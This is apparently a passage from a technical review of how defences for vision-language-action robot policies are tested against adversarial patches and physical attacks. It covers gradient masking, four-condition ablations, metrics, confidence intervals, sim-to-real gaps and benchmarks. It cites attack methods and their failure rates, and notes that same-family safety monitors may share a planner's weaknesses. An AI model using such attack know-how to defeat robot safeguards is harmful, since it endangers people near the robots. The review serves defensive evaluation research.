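In the 2025 tests of Rein-EAD, the defence that moves its camera, every attack on face recognition that Yang and colleagues designed around the defence was less effective than an ordinary patch. This too may be a sign of hidden gradients, but it doesn't prove it, because the searches for these attacks may have been too short.

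Some newer robot defences could also hide gradients. RECLAIM keeps or rejects each of nine image edits, and VPC, the check against the joint sensors, blocks whole image regions one at a time. Discrete choices like these leave little gradient for an attack search to follow. CertVLA's certificates don't have this weakness, because they rest on a proof rather than on how well anyone searched for attacks.

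An attack that uses only the model's outputs avoids the problem of hidden gradients, but it is a useful test only if the attack is strong. The black-box attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* tries many slightly different patches and learns from the actions they cause. In its main simulated setting, it made OpenVLA fail in 86.0% of attempts. An older attack, adapted to work without gradients, made it fail in 42.3%, hardly more than the 39.5% with a harmless picture in view. A developer who tried only the adapted attack might have concluded that OpenVLA needed no defence.

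### Testing a hybrid part by part

Testers have to attack all parts of a hybrid defence at once. If one patch beats the image cleaner and a different patch beats the hardened encoder, testers still don't know whether any single patch beats both. To measure what each part contributes, they need to test four conditions: no defence, the model-based part alone, the physical part alone, and both together. The attacker has to search for a new patch in each condition, because reusing one made for the undefended robot would make the defences look more effective than they are.

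In this invented example, the robot finishes 90% of its tasks when there is no attacker. The table gives its success rates under attack.

| | Without the physical part | With the physical part |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model-based part | 10% | 50% |
| With the model-based part | 40% | 75% |

The hybrid does 25 points better than its stronger part, so both parts are worth having. Whether they help each other depends on how one measures it. In percentage points, the model-based part adds 30 on its own and 25 when the physical part is already there:

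$$(75-50)-(40-10)=-5$$

By this measure the parts overlap a little. However, the physical part has already recovered half of the 80 points lost to the attack, which leaves less for the model-based part to recover. A second measure is the share of the remaining loss that the model-based part recovers. That share is 37.5% when it works alone and 62.5% when it works with the physical part, so by this second measure the parts help each other. If the combined rate were 45%, both measures would show interference, because the robot would perform worse than with the physical part alone. Developers should publish all four rates and choose their measure before the test.

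Measuring an interaction also takes many runs. With 100 runs per condition, the hybrid's 25-point advantage is clearly real, because its margin of error is about 13 points. But the interaction of −5 points has a margin of about 17 points, so even its sign is uncertain. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 1,200 runs per condition.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, used a similar design to study pairs of ordinary disturbances, such as a moved camera and a noisy image, with 2,000 trials for each combination. Let $s_{11}$ be the success rate with both disturbances, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, and $s_{00}$ the rate with neither. Their measure of interaction then simplifies to

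$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{01}+s_{10}+s_{11})^2}$$

The measure of interaction between two disturbances is zero when each cuts success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. The values for OpenVLA-OFT were consistently negative, so two disturbances together reduced success more than their separate effects would predict.

The same design would work for testing defences, but it would need a different formula. If defences replace the disturbances, $s_{00}$ is the success rate of the undefended robot, which a strong attack brings close to zero. $\Delta$ is then negative for almost any two useful defences. In the invented example it is −0.04, even though the hybrid clearly outperforms each defence alone.

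Published results for the hybrid defences don't cover all four conditions. Yang and colleagues report three for Rein-EAD: an ordinary model with one view, an ordinary model with random camera movement, and the trained perception model with random movement. They don't report the trained perception model with one view, so it's unclear how much of its benefit depends on movement. Lu and colleagues tested their mask-trained OpenVLA only together with CertVLA's masking checks. VPC can't be split this way because it can't use the joint readings without the encoder's features. Blocking random regions whenever the alarm sounds would be a reasonable substitute, and would show how much finding the right regions matters.

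### What to measure

In their security survey, Liu and colleagues argue that a detection rate is not enough to judge a defence. A defence that never let the robot act would stop every attack but be useless. Liu and colleagues would also measure how much a defence reduces success on clean tasks, how often it stops the robot needlessly, how much delay it adds, how often it intervenes and how often the robot recovers.

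A defence can score well on average and still fail on one suite of tasks. In the detection tests of *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, an older detector called ARMOR averaged 0.85 against Lu and colleagues' patch on OpenVLA, but scored 0.56 in its worst suite. Guessing would score 0.5, so ARMOR would give a robot doing that kind of task almost no protection.

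Counting tasks with at least one success, instead of successful runs, can overstate a defence's success even more. In the tests of RECLAIM, the defended robot succeeded at least once on 95% of the tasks, while its success rate over all runs on the Object suite was 70.0%. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so this measure is a poor indicator of reliability.

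Navigation studies often weight success by path length. For $M$ runs, the score is

$$\text{SPL}=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}s_k\,\frac{d_k}{\max(d_k,p_k)}$$

where $s_k$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_k$ is the length of the shortest path and $p_k$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that walks twice as far as necessary gets half a point. The score would therefore reveal the cost of a defence that sends the agent on detours for better views. In their navigation survey, Wang and colleagues say that a safe system should score as high as possible on this and similar measures. But the formula ignores collisions, so an agent that knocks over a lamp on the shortest route gets full marks.

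Trajectory error measures some of the danger that success rates leave out. Watanabe and colleagues measured how far the gripper strayed from its normal path in runs that failed under the attack light. On the Object suite under random spotlights, colour augmentation made failures rare and cut the average deviation in failed runs from 18.3 to 7.9 centimetres. But the largest deviation was 54.7 centimetres without augmentation and 56.0 with it, so a robot that rarely fails may still need as much clear space around it.

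An ordinary success rate applies only to the attacks tested. CertVLA's certified share covers every attack within the stated limits, but it means little unless the developers say how large a deviation they permit. They should also report false alarms both per frame and per run, and the delay before an alarm, since a robot may be unable to recover if the alarm comes late.

For robots with a separate planner, Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how often an attack changes the plan and how often it achieves its aim in the physical scene. If an attack changes 80% of plans but achieves its aim in only 20% of runs, a safety check may have stopped it in the other runs, or the robot's arm may have failed to carry out the plan.

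### Why failure rates from different papers can't be ranked

Two groups can test the same attack on the same policy and get very different results. Xu and colleagues found that their EDPA patch raised π0's average failure rate from 15% to 46%. Wang, Xu and Li found that EDPA raised π0's failure rate only from 8% to 18.5%. The second group apparently made its patches from Spatial tasks alone, which may explain much of the difference. A defence that left π0 failing 25% of the time would seem helpful against the stronger patches but harmful against the weaker ones.

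The choice of policy matters just as much. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues ran the same attacks on several policies. UADA caused 100% failure on OpenVLA and 39.5% on SpatialVLA, which has added information about 3D positions. Another attack, TMA, caused 100% failure on OpenVLA, 54.7% on SpatialVLA and 24.8% on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. *AttackVLA* counts every unfinished task as a success for these attacks, so some of these failures would have happened without an attack.

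Subtracting the failure rate without a patch doesn't fully solve this problem, because even a harmless patch can cause failures. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of attempts with nothing added to the scene and 39.5% with a harmless patch. The size of this effect will differ between studies that put patches in different places.

A fair comparison tests each defence with the same saved model, patches, positions and starting states, so that researchers can compare results task by task. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) describes a paired test for ordinary robustness, in which a new method and its baseline attempted the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With changed camera views, one version of the method succeeded on 71 tasks where its baseline failed, and failed on 9 where its baseline succeeded. If the two were equally good, those 80 tasks should split about evenly,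 so the advantage is almost certainly real. For a version built on a different base model, the split was 31 to 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

### How much twenty trials can show

Real-robot tests are slow, so researchers often run only a few trials. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. With an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

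$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 16 successes in 20 trials, this comes to $(0.896\pm 0.200)/1.192$, or about 58% to 92%. For 5 successes in 20, it is about 11% to 47%.

The table applies the formula to four defences tested on real robot arms under attack. The last column uses Newcombe's method to combine each pair of intervals into a range for the improvement, in percentage points.

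| Defence | Without it | With it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertVLA | 4 of 10 (17–69%) | 6 of 10 (31–83%) | −21 to +53 |
| VPC | 5 of 20 (11–47%) | 16 of 20 (58–92%) | +24 to +73 |
| ChromaGuard, red or blue ball | 17 of 80 (14–31%) | 71 of 80 (80–94%) | +54 to +77 |
| SARF, three tasks | 69 of 300 (19–28%) | 195 of 300 (59–70%) | +34 to +49 |

VPC's benefit is real, but its size is very uncertain. CertVLA's two extra successes are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit, or some harm. VPC detected the patch in all 20 trials, but even this perfect score is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 84%.

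These intervals reflect only chance differences between trials. SARF's 300 trials all used one printed patch, so they are good evidence about that patch but much weaker evidence about others an attacker might print. Testing ten patches from separate searches, with 30 trials each, would take the same robot time and show how much results vary between patches.

### From the simulator to the robot

When *AttackVLA* appeared in November 2025, most published attacks on VLA models had not been tested in the real world. Liu and colleagues recommend three levels of testing. The first uses a standard simulator for large, repeatable experiments, the second checks whether the results hold under realistic camera and sensor effects, and the third uses a real robot. For dangerous tests, they advise safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

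Realistic sensor effects are easy to overlook when testing in simulation. LIBERO doesn't render shadows or reflections by default, so Watanabe and colleagues had to switch them on to test their spotlight. A simulator may also lack the tasks that would expose a defence's side effects. Colour augmentation looked like a complete success on LIBERO, and its side effect showed up only in a grayscale test and a real-world task with two coloured balls.

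Two results suggest that a simulated failure rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a real robot. Simulated electromagnetic stripes hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, but real ones stopped the arm every time. In SARF's tests, an adversarial patch made the simulated OpenVLA fail every task, while the undefended real arm still succeeded in 23% of trials. The simulated and real tasks differed in both cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

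### Robots that fail without an attacker

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with only tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. Policies that scored above 90% fell to nearly zero when the researchers moved the objects further or slightly changed the task. On the Goal suite with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts, but OpenVLA and π0 always failed. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the empty spot. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the robot's movements.

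This fragility makes it harder to say what counts as an attack. If moving a bowl a short distance makes a robot fail every time, someone who nudges the bowl does as much damage as someone who spends hours optimising a patch. The fragility also makes defences harder to test. A policy that replays a memorised movement depends less on the image, so a patch has less effect. Adversarial training could therefore raise success under attack by making the policy rely more on memory. This would look like robustness on the standard LIBERO score, but moving the objects during the test would expose it.

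Zhou and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that policies rely on memorisation instead of real perception. Fei and colleagues found that success fell almost to zero when they blacked out every camera. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. These policies evidently use their cameras, although an all-black image is so unfamiliar that it might also disrupt a memorised movement. Blacking out one camera at a time would be a useful check on defended policies too, because Zhang and colleagues cite "view collapse", in which a policy apparently stops using one of its views properly, as a known failure of adversarial training.

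LIBERO-Plus varies seven properties of the scene, robot and instruction in 10,030 tasks. These are success rates in percent from the study that introduced it:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
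| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. For example, the camera may move to as much as twice its normal distance. Still, OpenVLA does worst in every row, and attack and defence studies use it more than any other policy. This general weakness may explain some of the success of patches against it and some of the benefit of defences.

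Training on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations raised the overall success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The extra demonstrations covered the same kinds of change as the test, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would cope with other kinds.

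Newer policies cope much better with ordinary changes to their tasks. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5. Its policy succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with a changed starting pose, while none of the ten models in the 2025 study exceeded about 50%. But coping with ordinary changes doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks. LaWAM, another recent policy, failed more than half the time with a patch that Liu and colleagues had optimised on a different policy, using only demonstrations from the Long suite. The published tests of encoder retraining all use OpenVLA, so they don't show how much retraining would help these stronger policies.

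### Shared benchmarks and verification

Wang and colleagues reported in a 2025 survey that many navigation studies gave only qualitative results. The others mostly used different or purpose-built datasets and didn't compare their methods directly with alternatives. Wang and colleagues also found no systematic approach to verification, such as calculating how much an input can change without affecting the agent's output.

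Researchers have since partly addressed the complaint about datasets, at least for robot arms. Many now use LIBERO, and *AttackVLA* provides a common procedure for nine attacks. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues describe another benchmark, VLA-Risk, with 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes. AttackVLA and VLA-Risk mainly test how policies perform under attack, and there seems to be no 2026 benchmark that compares a broad set of defences under the same adaptive attacks.

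In August 2026, Liu and colleagues still described a unified benchmark as a goal. They want the same tasks to cover normal operation, malicious instructions, sensor interference, false information about the scene, poisoned memory, altered actions and attacks that spread between robots. The attack tests should include only tasks the robot can finish when nobody interferes.

Results on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 attempts per task on LIBERO-PRO, while *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used 20, following the benchmark's official protocol. At 20 per task, each reported figure is based on 200 attempts and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points near 50% success.

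Wang and colleagues also suggest using large models such as GPT-4 as graders to save human effort. That could be risky in security tests, because a grader from the same model family as the planner may share its weaknesses, just as a safety monitor from that family may.

CertVLA is the clearest response so far to the lack of verification, but it covers robot arms. The navigation agents that the survey reviewed seem to have no comparable certificate.
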